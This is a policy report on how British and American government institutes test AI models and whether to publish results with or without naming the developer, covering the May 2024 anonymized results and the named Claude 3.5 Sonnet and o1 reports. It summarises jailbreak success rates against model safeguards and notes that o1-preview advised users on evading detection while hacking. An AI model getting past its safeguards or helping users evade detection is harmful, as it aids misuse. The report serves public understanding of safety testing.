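# Anonymized versus attributed publication of government AI test results

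## Who tests AI models for governments, and what can they do with the results?

Several governments now run their own tests on advanced AI models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Government scientists test whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether the developer's protections hold up under attack. They can then publish a result with the model and its developer named (attributed publication), publish it under a label that conceals both (anonymized publication), or keep it private. The decision is awkward because testers mostly depend on developers for access, and developers don't like having bad results published under their names.

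### The British and American testers

The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note added to its *Fourth progress report*; the abbreviation UK AISI fits both names. It had about two dozen researchers three months after its launch and now has more than 100 technical staff.

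*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the institute's founding paper, gave the UK government's two reasons for having a state tester. The first was that developers' own safety research followed no common standard, so governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations". The second was that only governments could test for some national security dangers, because the tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. Public accountability is a reason to publish a good deal about the tests, but the sensitivity of that knowledge is a reason to withhold a good deal.

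In a statement dated 9 February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024) said it would test how models could be misused, above all to help with chemical and biological weapons and cyber-attacks. It would also test the effects of AI on individuals and society, and the abilities of models that act online with little supervision. It would test safeguards too, which are the training and filters meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Its methods included automated question sets, "red-teaming", in which experts play the attacker, and studies of whether a model helps a would-be criminal more than a web search does.

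The US government announced an AI Safety Institute in the same month as the British launch and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By late October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). The new wording matches President Trump's campaign to replace the term "AI" with "SI", which Hendrix describes in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026). Most of the centre's published model tests appeared under the name CAISI.

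CAISI's remit overlaps with UK AISI's but differs in emphasis. In *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST tasks the centre with making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre must also assess "adversary" systems, including by searching for hidden backdoors and foreign influence. The British statement of 2024 includes no similar task for adversary systems. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before and after release.

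Neither body licenses models, so a developer can release a model immediately after a damning report from either one. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes Lutnick as saying in May 2025, "we're not going to regulate it." UK AISI wrote in its 2024 statement that it was "not a regulator" and was not responsible for developers' release decisions. This had not changed by November 2026, when the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reviewed it. The committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or any action when the public tester and the company disagree about safety.

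### What a tester needs from a developer

A pre-deployment evaluation, a test carried out before a model's public release, can give the developer time to fix a fault before anyone can exploit it. At that stage, the only copies of the model are on the developer's own computers, so testers need the developer's permission to access it. This access is voluntary, meaning the developer can refuse it or later withdraw it without breaking a law.

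Testers also want a version of the model with its safeguards switched off. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and on a scored test a refusal can look the same as not knowing the answer. Removing the safeguards lets testers measure what the model could do for someone who got past them. If the model is closed, meaning the developer keeps it on its own servers, only the developer can remove them cleanly. The alternative is a jailbreak, an input designed to get a model past its safeguards. In UK AISI's early work with the company Faculty AI, testers broke one model's safeguards immediately using basic prompts, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours. But a jailbreak that works on one question may fail on the next, so a low score is hard to interpret.

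Developers can also give testers technical help. They know how their safeguards fit together and which version of a model they intend to ship, and they can lift usage limits and explain odd results. An outsider can work out some of this, but slowly.

Testers need much less cooperation from the developer once a model is on sale. They can use it as any customer can, but the safeguards stay on and the developer's terms apply. UK AISI's first published results, in May 2024, came from tests of models that were already publicly available.

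Testers of open-weight models are almost entirely free of the developer's control. The developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and cannot take them back. Anyone can download them, run the model privately and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026, and CAISI assessed it. CAISI had assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, that April.

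UK AISI has measured part of what testers would miss if they could fully study only open-weight models. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A tester without any developer's cooperation would therefore be studying cyber abilities roughly half a year behind the frontier, and would get access to the newest closed models at the same time as everyone else.

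### Six ways to disclose a result

"Publish or don't publish" is too coarse a description of what testers do with a finding. They and their governments have used at least six forms of disclosure:

- A private report to the developer. UK AISI gives companies feedback on the models it tests, with no warranty that the feedback is accurate.
- A briefing within government. In late November 2026 UK AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing risks from AI; the published version is de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.
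- Aggregate publication, which gives trends or averages over many models. UK AISI reported in February 2024 that the accuracy of language models on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% in two years.
- Anonymized publication, which gives results model by model under concealing labels. UK AISI's May 2024 results covered five models identified only by colours, and it declined to say which they were, according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.
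- Attributed publication. In an April 2026 open letter, summarised in Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses*, British ministers told business leaders that UK AISI had found Anthropic's Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model.
- A summary in the developer's own system card, the safety document issued with a model. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent, in July 2025, described jailbreaks that UK AISI had found.

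A finding can begin as a briefing and later become public. Burnham's letter did so because the Prime Minister asked for it to be made public, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) are about the whole field: current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and AI capabilities could outrun human oversight. Such a warning does not embarrass any particular company, so it is probably easier to release than a bad score for one firm's unreleased model.

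Whoever publishes the finding also controls its wording. The developer decides how to present the government's finding in a system card, and readers may have no independent account to check it against. If the tester publishes an attributed report, it chooses the wording itself, even if the developer has seen a draft.

In its February 2024 statement, UK AISI committed to very little about publishing test results. It planned to release only "a select portion" of its findings and to withhold commercial secrets, national security information and other sensitive material. It would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests. It also warned that its evaluations were not comprehensive and that it did not intend to designate any system as "safe". The statement contains no rule on whether published results would include names, and no criteria for choosing which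 results to publish.

In practice, UK AISI was already leaving names out. The same document reports several results from its early work without identifying any of the models. In one test, a model gave career advice to fictional teenagers interested in French and history. It recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time when the parents were affluent and 13% when they were not. A parent reading this result could not tell which chatbot to be wary of.

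### The dispute over voluntary access

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, published the best-developed early criticism of this arrangement. Before the Bletchley summit, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised UK AISI pre-release access to their latest models. Six months later, the institute's *Safety first?* (2024) reported that three of the four major developers had failed to provide it. The count came from press reports, and Computer Weekly traced it to Politico.

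The researchers also objected that when developers did grant access, testers could usually only send prompts to the model through an API, the interface that paying software customers use, and could not see the training data. Small later changes to a product could override its safety features, so a developer might show the testers one version and sell the public another. If the tests went badly, UK AISI could not block the release or attach conditions to it. The researchers compared this to testing drugs by standards the manufacturer had set, with no regulator able to refuse approval. "A testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute", they concluded. They wanted Parliament to let UK AISI and other regulators compel access to models, training data and documentation, and stop unsafe releases. They also warned that established safety regulators typically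 cost more than £100 million a year to run.

The closest UK AISI came to replying was a passage in one of its own blog posts, which Computer Weekly quoted alongside the criticism. UK AISI said it was "acutely aware" that models might behave differently in real use than in its evaluations, and repeated that its work gave no assurance that a model was safe or unsafe. It thereby conceded much of the Ada Lovelace Institute's argument about the limits of testing, but did not address the complaint about access and powers.

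Another think tank, the Tony Blair Institute, made a more direct counter-argument in *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right*. The paper supported a narrow law on advanced AI but argued that UK AISI itself should not become a regulator, because that would threaten its standing as a trusted, independent technical body. The worry is reasonable, since a law might force a company to hand over a model, but it would be harder to force the company's engineers to help candidly and quickly. However, trust had not secured the promised access in the spring of 2024.

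Evidence since then supports both sides. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment evaluations, which depended on developers giving it access. The paper also describes how fragile this arrangement is. In September 2026, the White House asked companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and UK AISI regained access only after 17 days.

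In October 2026 the British government proposed a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, as Smith (2026) reported in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. The bill had not become law by the end of November. Enforcement would be hard because most leading developers are American or Chinese and outside British jurisdiction. To address this, the Ada Lovelace Institute proposed making access a condition of doing business in Britain, a market of nearly 70 million people. No one has tested whether a large developer would accept that condition or leave the market.

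For now, both institutes have to rely on persuasion, and publicity is one of the few forms of pressure open to them. But they would be putting that pressure on companies whose cooperation they will want again for the next model, perhaps within weeks. How hard this trade-off is depends on whether naming a developer leads it to act when a private report or an anonymous result would not, and on whether a developer named in an adverse finding gives the testers less access the next time. Evidence can help answer both questions.

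## What did the UK's May 2024 results show, and what did leaving out the names hide?

UK AISI published its first detailed test results on 20 May 2024, the day before an international AI summit opened in Seoul. The institute's progress report described them as the headline results of an exercise it had run that April. They covered five language models that major developers had already released. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* called the models Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Each model kept its colour across tests, so readers could compare Green with Purple without knowing which models they were.

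### Four sets of tests

The cyber tests were "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the model must get past an obstacle to find a hidden string of text. UK AISI used 83 public challenges for high-school students, 12 public ones for university students and 10 private ones that experts had written for it. A model had three attempts at each challenge and passed if any of them worked. The most capable models solved more than half of the school-level set. At university level they could sometimes reverse-engineer a file, but they failed at the other types of problem. UK AISI included the private challenges to check for memorisation, since solutions to the public ones might have been in the models' training data. The models did about as well on the private challenges as on the public ones, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the scores.

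For chemistry and biology, UK AISI wrote more than 600 private questions and gave them to the models and to human experts. The experts had PhDs or relevant work experience, could search the web and had up to an hour per question. Most models performed about as well as the experts. Green was slightly weaker, and Yellow gave incomplete answers more often. Purple beat the experts at suggesting experimental approaches in advanced biology. Some models invented function names when asked to write code for laboratory robots.

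The expert baseline came from fewer people than the number of questions suggests. Only two experts answered the basic biology questions, and three answered those on advanced chemistry. Another language model graded the answers. It almost never passed an answer that human graders had judged wrong, but it agreed with them much less closely on which answers were partly right. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with the human graders was 0.52, compared with 0.8 among the humans themselves.

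The agent tests measured whether a model could carry out software tasks on its own, using tools for running code and editing files. Short tasks would take a human expert less than an hour, and long ones could take four to 20 hours. Purple and Blue completed 20–40% of the short tasks and none of the long ones. Green completed fewer than 10% of the short tasks. The models often planned well at the start of a long task, then failed to test their work or correct early mistakes.

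UK AISI tested the safeguards of Red, Purple, Blue and Green, and didn't explain why it left out Yellow. The testers first asked for harmful information directly. Some of the questions came from HarmBench, a public set, and others came from a private set of questions that few people would have an innocent reason to ask. They then repeated the test with basic jailbreaks, using only the access that any paying customer has.

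Without a jailbreak, most of the models complied with relatively few requests, but Green complied with up to 28% of the private ones. With a jailbreak, all four models complied at least once in five attempts with almost every question. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* gave the range as 90% to 100%. The testers also asked harmless questions on similar subjects and found that the jailbreaks didn't substantially reduce the models' accuracy.

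The May 2024 scores are now out of date. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. By May 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

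### What could readers do with Green's 28%?

Green's result was the clearest difference between the four models' safeguards. When asked for dangerous information in plain words, Green complied up to 28% of the time on the private questions. UK AISI measured whether the models complied with harmful requests but not whether their answers were correct, so some of Green's answers may have been useless to a criminal. Even so, complying this often without any trickery is a fault that the model's developer should want to fix and its users would want to know about.

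A company choosing a chatbot for its staff would have wanted to avoid Green, or at least put its own filter in front of it, but it could do neither because it didn't know which product Green was. It couldn't even tell whether the chatbot it already used was among the five. It could distrust every chatbot equally, but that would be unfair to the developers whose models mostly refused. TechCentral.ie's *Popular LLMs are insecure, UK AI Safety Institute warns* (2024) gave corporate technology chiefs roughly this advice, whichever chatbot their company had bought. It warned that they might need more expertise to deal with new security challenges.

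If the models had been named, a journalist could have asked Green's developer why the model complied so often and whether the company had fixed it. Without the name, the journalist could only ask every large developer whether Green was theirs, and a company has little reason to answer that. The 28% figure got little attention. Computer Weekly, Infosecurity Magazine and Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* all covered the results in some detail without mentioning it, reporting only the general finding that some models would produce harmful answers without a jailbreak. UK AISI's own summary had described the finding the same way, so anonymity may not fully explain the lack of attention.

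Legislators would have found the results more useful, at least for making general law. A law on safeguards would apply to every developer, so the finding that all four tested models were vulnerable to simple attacks is a better argument for one than a single company's bad score. Saqib Bhatti, then a junior technology minister, had told Tech.eu the week before that legislation would come "eventually" and that testing would inform it.

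Names matter much more when legislators want to hold a particular company to account. According to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked later that month which models UK AISI had tested before deployment, what it had found, whether the developers had made changes and whether any had declined to. The committee also asked the government to name any developer that had refused access. These requests were about unreleased models, so they didn't cover the five colours. But an MP who wanted to question Green's developer would have needed much the same information.

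Rival developers knew a little more than the public did. UK AISI had shared detailed findings with each developer about its own model, so each could presumably tell which colour stood for its model. Blue's developer, for example, could see that another model refused less often than its own, but it couldn't win customers by telling them which one. Leaving out the names therefore removed one of the usual ways a bad safety score can cost a company money.

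Green's developer was probably the only party outside government that knew whose model the 28% figure described, and it had the detailed findings it needed to investigate. A private report can be enough to get a fault fixed, but here the developer would have faced no questions from customers or reporters if it had done nothing. Outsiders had no way to find out whether it acted.

### How the press covered models without names

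Reporters had no company to name, so they wrote about chatbots in general. A typical headline, in the Scottish political magazine Holyrood, was *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to dangerous prompts, UK Government finds* (Villegas, 2024). Infosecurity Magazine's headline also applied the finding to chatbots in general.

Some coverage mentioned specific companies anyway. TechRadar's *AI guardrails can be easily beaten, even if you don't mean to* noted that the government had withheld the five names, and contrasted the findings with the safety claims of leading developers "such as OpenAI, Meta and Google". A casual reader could easily conclude that UK AISI had tested all three companies' models and that all had failed. Anonymity therefore didn't fully protect well-known developers from bad publicity, and some of the blame may have fallen on companies whose models UK AISI hadn't tested.

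Press reports also changed some details. Infosecurity Magazine correctly reported that UK AISI had tested the safeguards of only four models, but called them four "of the most used" chatbots. UK AISI had said only that major labs had released the models and that the public already used them. TechCentral.ie reported that the safeguards in all five models were ineffective. UK AISI's wording probably caused that error, because its summary said "all tested LLMs" were vulnerable, and readers had to reach the safeguards section to learn that Yellow wasn't one of them. If UK AISI had identified Yellow, its developer would have had an obvious reason to ask for a correction.

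### What the colours kept and what they removed

Leaving out the names hid very little about the jailbreak finding. Every model failed, so customers couldn't have avoided the problem by switching products. Comparing the exact failure rates could have been misleading even with names, because UK AISI had tuned a separate attack for each model. A small difference between two models might have come from the quality of the attacks.

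The colours also let readers combine a model's results from different tests. Green was the most willing to answer harmful questions without a jailbreak, but it was slightly weaker than the experts in chemistry and biology and completed fewer short agent tasks than Purple or Blue. This is mildly reassuring, because the model that refused least was among the less capable ones. An average over all the models would have hidden both facts and made the 28% look like a mild weakness across the industry, when it was mostly one developer's problem.

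Without the models' names, outside researchers couldn't check the results. Much of the test material was public, including HarmBench and the school and university cyber challenges. UK AISI had also released Inspect, the software it used to run its tests, earlier that month. With a model's name and version number, another laboratory could have repeated the public tests and reported whether it got similar scores. It couldn't have repeated the private questions, but agreement on the public ones would have given readers some reason to trust the rest.

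Names would also have helped outsiders clear up small inconsistencies. The AI Security Institute says that it evaluated Purple, Green and Blue on both short and long agent tasks, but then says that it did not assess Green on the long ones. Five months later, its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* referred to its published results for "4 large language models", although the original had five. The smaller number may refer to the safeguards tests, or it may be a slip. Neither inconsistency changes the main findings, but the public had no way to resolve them.

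Readers also couldn't follow a model over time. In December 2025, Computer Weekly reported that UK AISI's testers needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests, up from minutes earlier. Every system still had some weakness, and protection varied widely between them. Nothing in the published record connects Green to any later model, so readers can't tell whether its successors were among those that improved.

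### Could readers have worked out the names?

People immediately began trying to identify the unnamed models. Tech.eu quoted a post by Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, who doubted that the tests had included OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Project Astra. The dates support her doubt, because UK AISI ran the exercise in April on models that were already public, and the two companies unveiled these systems only the week before the results came out. Dates like these can help rule out a model, but identifying one is much harder.

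A determined laboratory might have learned more by matching scores. Only a few major developers had leading models on sale in April 2024, so there were few candidates. The laboratory could have run the public cyber challenges and HarmBench on each one, then looked for the results most like Green's. Every extra test would have helped, because two models were less likely to tie on four measures than on one. Each model kept the same colour across tests, which made matching easier. UK AISI could have prevented this by changing the colours for each test, but then readers could not have seen that Green had weaker safeguards and was also less capable.

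Outsiders would have struggled to match the results to named models with confidence. Models give different answers on different runs, and developers often update them without changing the product's name. On the university-level set, solving one more challenge would raise a model's score by more than eight percentage points. UK AISI had also withheld its jailbreaks and private questions, so nobody outside could reproduce the 28%. A laboratory might have found a likely candidate without being able to prove the match, and publishing a wrong guess would have unfairly harmed a developer.

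The developers could have undone the anonymity more easily. If all but one had announced their colours, the last would have been identified by elimination. Developers with good results had a commercial reason to announce theirs, although they might have hesitated to set a precedent that could hurt them next time. Elimination would also not have been fully reliable, because UK AISI didn't say whether the five models came from five different companies.

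### Why did UK AISI withhold the names?

The UK's AI Security Institute gave no reason for leaving out the models' names when it published the results. Its only comment on this was a note in brackets, "models are anonymised". Computer Weekly did not report a reason for the institute's refusal to identify them either.

Official statements from before and after the release come close to explaining why the names were left out, but none is about these five models. The February 2024 statement set limits on publishing sensitive information, but those limits didn't mention names. In November 2024, Ilott and Leung, then the institute's director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that the institute couldn't release all its results because they "often contain sensitive material".

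A minister came closer in January 2026, in a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An MP had asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI early access to their latest models. Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models it is testing or has access to, because of "commercial and security sensitivities". But he was answering 20 months after the May 2024 results, under a different government, and about unreleased models. A company's plans for an unreleased model are an obvious commercial secret, unlike the existence of a chatbot that anyone can buy.

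Any other explanation is an inference. The most plausible is that UK AISI wanted to protect its relationships with developers. It probably didn't need their help for this exercise, because it had tested the safeguards through ordinary customer access. But testing future models before release did require their help, and most of the major developers had reportedly not yet given it early access. Publishing an embarrassing result with a developer's name attached could have made that access harder to get. It would also have been awkward because the British government was co-hosting the Seoul summit, where 16 AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments.

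Security could also have been a reason to leave out the names. Naming Green would have let would-be criminals know which model to ask. That risk was real but probably small, since anyone could have tried the leading chatbots in an afternoon, and basic jailbreaks worked on all four tested models.

Another possible reason for the anonymity is scientific caution, since UK AISI's methods were new and it was still setting up an external panel to review its future publications. Journalists would probably have turned five named models into a league table, even if UK AISI had warned against it. A developer near the top could also have advertised its position as a government endorsement. But scientific caution alone doesn't require anonymity, because UK AISI could have named the models and explained the limits of the tests beside the scores.

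The institute's internal practices fit more than one of these explanations. In October 2024, the AI Security Institute disclosed that it assigned a code name to each main AI company and each pre-deployment exercise. It also limited sensitive information to staff who needed it. Its founding paper suggested it could act as a "trusted intermediary", because competition law and trade secrets make it hard for AI companies to share safety information with each other. An organisation with that role would be reluctant to reveal one company's weaknesses to its rivals.

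In November 2024, six months after the results came out, Ilott and Leung named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with UK AISI to test their most advanced models. They also reported that the institute had evaluated 16 models in its first year, but they didn't say which companies had made the five models identified only by colour in the May results.

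## What did the named US–UK reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI o1 show?

Six months after publishing results for five models identified only by colour, UK AISI published a report that named the model on its cover. The report, produced jointly with US AISI and published on 19 November 2024, covered the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released four weeks earlier. The two institutes published a second report on 18 December, about OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) described the Sonnet results as the first that the institutes had shared from parallel tests of a model before its release.

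### The agreements behind the tests

According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the developers' promise of early access for UK AISI dated back to May 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. British officials then asked for the models' weights, which the companies considered out of the question. The officials dropped the request when they realised a chat interface was enough for the tests they had in mind.

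To limit who could see the tests, the companies also agreed not to log them on their servers, and the government testers agreed not to enter classified information. The testers could ask about a harmless virus instead, on the reasoning that a model able to plan experiments with it could do the same with a dangerous one.

On 29 August 2024, NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* that US AISI had signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. These would give US AISI its own access to major new models before and after their release. US AISI would also work with UK AISI to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The announcement didn't mention publishing results or any right for the companies to review them.

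The memoranda weren't legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Both companies welcomed them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that it was "important that this happens at the national level", which Jackson took as a dig at a California safety bill that the state's legislature had passed that same week. The bill carried penalties, so voluntary testing probably looked better to both companies.

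UK AISI had tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June and passed the results to US AISI. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post from that month, expressed suspicion that UK AISI had been given only very shallow access, and warned that a tester with such access could miss dangerous abilities that users would find later with more time and better techniques.

### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

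US AISI and UK AISI tested the upgraded model during "a limited period of access" but did not say how long it lasted. The US testers probably had less than eight weeks, since 54 days separated their agreement with Anthropic from the model's release. The institutes ran separate tests in four areas: biology, cyber-attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. They compared the model with the earlier Sonnet and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o.

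UK AISI's cyber tests consisted of 47 challenges, 32 of them private, which experts had sorted by the skill they required. A model passed a challenge if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The new Sonnet passed 90% of the challenges at the level of a technical non-expert, such as a software engineer with little security knowledge. It passed 36% of those at apprentice level, which corresponds to one to three years in a cybersecurity job. The old Sonnet passed 82% and 29% at those levels. US AISI used 40 public challenges from hacking competitions. The new Sonnet passed 32.5% of them, and the best comparison model passed 35%.

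These gaps are small. The new Sonnet beat the old one by just one of UK AISI's 14 apprentice-level challenges, and it trailed the best comparison model by one challenge on the American set.

To test software and AI development skills, US AISI gave the new Sonnet nine machine-learning problems. A score of 0% meant no improvement on a simple starting solution, and 100% meant matching the best human entry. The new Sonnet averaged 57%. The best comparison model averaged 48%, according to the institutes' summary. On UK AISI's own tasks, the new Sonnet succeeded 66% of the time in software engineering, against 64% for the old one. It led more clearly in general reasoning, with 47% against 35% for GPT-4o.

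The biology results came from US AISI alone. It used public multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, for which PhD-level experts had already set a baseline. With software tools, the new Sonnet was slightly better than the experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. It was about as good at reading tables from research papers, and clearly worse in the other three categories: cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures.

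The worst results in either report came from the safeguards tests. One jailbreak, which UK AISI had developed for the old Sonnet, got the new one to comply with 78% of harmful requests from a public set on a single try and 98% within five tries. On private questions about criminal activity, the rates were 72% and 85%. When the model was working as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task, another jailbreak raised its compliance with harmful requests from 13% to 84%.

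The same attack had worked on the old Sonnet almost every time, so the new one resisted it a little better. But an attack usually works best on the model it was built for, so this may not reflect stronger safeguards in general. Of two other attacks, the new Sonnet was more vulnerable than the old one to one and less vulnerable to the other.

US AISI rated the usefulness of the model's answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5. Without a jailbreak, 98% of the answers got the lowest score. With each of the four jailbreaks US AISI tried, at least half scored 4 or 5. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors" from getting answers to malicious questions.

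### OpenAI o1

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) received a version of o1 that had trouble using software tools and formatting its output, and that lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release. The testers adjusted their own software to help the model recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher.

In *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, NIST compared o1 with the same two OpenAI models as before and both versions of Sonnet. It judged o1 to be largely on par with them, apart from extra ability in cryptography. On the 40 public cyber challenges, o1 passed 45%, while the best comparison model passed 35%. o1 solved every challenge that any of the others solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them solved.

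OpenAI o1 did less well on UK AISI's tests. It passed 36% of the apprentice-level cyber challenges, compared with 46% for the new Sonnet, and succeeded on 50% of the software engineering tasks, compared with 67%. On general reasoning it scored 57%, almost the same as o1-preview's 58%. Its average on US AISI's machine-learning problems was 48%, one percentage point below the best comparison model.

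Again, only US AISI published biology results. It found o1 weaker than human experts in four of the five categories and similar to them at reading tables. When the testers asked the cloning questions 20 times and took the model's most common answer, o1 reached the experts' level. Scores mostly fell when they rewrote some sequence questions so that the model had to produce its own answer, so some of its success on multiple-choice questions may have come from ruling out wrong options.

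The o1 report has no safeguards section. The institutes didn't explain why, but testing the safeguards of a version without its full protections would have revealed little about the finished product. Because of the omission, the only government test results published on o1 don't cover how easily it could be jailbroken, which was the most embarrassing part of the Sonnet report.

Sources disagree on when OpenAI released o1. NIST gives 5 December 2024, also the date of OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024). Epoch AI's *o1* gives 17 December, probably because OpenAI opened the model to outside software developers that day. The US–UK report on o1 came out after both dates.

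### What did the names add?

A business that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 could learn that two governments had tested its chatbot's safeguards and that jailbreaks usually got past them. Unlike the company trying to avoid Green in May, it could then add its own filter or keep the model away from sensitive work. The Sonnet report also gave the model's full version number, whereas Tech.eu had pointed out in May that nobody knew whether UK AISI had tested the developers' latest versions.

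The names also let readers compare rival products, though mostly on capabilities. The safeguards tests compared the new Sonnet only with the old one, so a customer worried about jailbreaks couldn't tell whether switching to OpenAI would help. Neither report included this comparison, which was the one most likely to lose a developer customers.

The comparison models were already on sale, so the institutes could publish named results for them without early access. In the Sonnet report, for example, GPT-4o passed none of the apprentice-level cyber challenges. OpenAI was thus named in a report on a competitor's model, and it was still working with both institutes a month later. In the o1 report, UK AISI disclosed that o1-preview could warn users when a hacking technique might set off an alarm and advise them on avoiding detection. Neither finding was very damaging, however, so OpenAI's continued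 cooperation is weak evidence that a developer would tolerate worse ones.

Outsiders could also check the results. US AISI drew on public test sets in all four areas and published scores for individual cyber challenges and machine-learning problems. It also published the instructions it gave the language model that graded the jailbreak answers. Another laboratory could buy access to the same version of Sonnet and repeat much of the work. It couldn't repeat everything, because the grader was an unreleased version of Sonnet that almost never refuses requests.

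The institutes themselves provided the most useful check by including fresh results for the new Sonnet in the o1 report. There was no new version of the model, but its score on UK AISI's apprentice-level challenges rose from 36% to 46%. Its score on US AISI's machine-learning problems fell from 57% to 49%, and the old Sonnet's fell from 46% to 30%. US AISI had changed the time limits and the number of attempts. It had also left one of the nine problems out of its results, but that doesn't explain the new Sonnet's drop, because its November average without that problem would have been 58%.

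OpenAI o1 scored 36% on the apprentice-level challenges, ten percentage points below Sonnet's December score but equal to Sonnet's November score. Readers could see this only because both reports named Sonnet. The difference is also a good reason to be careful with named scores, since people can keep associating a headline figure with a company even when a change in the test would move it by ten points.

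Naming the models also helped readers catch errors in the reports. The Sonnet report dates the model's release to 10 October in one place and 22 October in another, but the version number ends in 20241022, which confirms the second date. One summary in the o1 report gives o1's apprentice-level cyber score as 46%, while the detailed results and NIST's summary both give 36%.

### What stayed hidden

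The institutes told readers not to take the results as an endorsement of either model or as a sign that it was "safe or appropriate for release". They said the comparisons between models were only "to aid scientific interpretation and research". A technical reason for this caution in the Sonnet report was that the testers had tuned their software to work well with the two Sonnets, which could have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

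NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* also softened the safeguards finding. It described the result as consistent with earlier research on other AI systems and noted that developers have other ways to prevent misuse. Both statements are fair, and they made the finding less damaging to Anthropic because they indicated that the problem wasn't unique to the company.

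The largest gap in the two reports is the absence of UK AISI's biology results. In both, the institute wrote that it was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time", so it evidently had findings to withhold. US AISI's published tests covered practical research tasks but not knowledge of biological weapons. Readers therefore got no direct answer to what may be the most important question, whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon. Naming the models may have made the findings harder to publish, because an attacker could have learned from them which model to use.

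Both institutes also concealed the details of their jailbreaks, using labels such as "Known Attack #1" for the attacks. UK AISI did not publish its private cyber challenges. For o1, specialists at the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped US AISI by reviewing records of the model's cyber work. The report lists the subjects they gave opinions on but does not include the opinions.

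The institutes had limited time for testing and expected users to find better techniques and more thorough jailbreaks after release, so their scores were more likely to be too low than too high. UK AISI wrote that it couldn't estimate the upper limit of o1's cyber abilities in the time it had.

### Did the developers see the text, and could it have changed the releases?

The institutes shared their initial findings with Anthropic and OpenAI before the models' release. They didn't disclose whether the companies also saw drafts of the reports, asked for changes or had any right to object. A developer would normally expect at least to check a report for commercial secrets, but nothing in either document confirms that this happened. The companies had clearly agreed to the tests, but it isn't known whether they had separately agreed to publication.

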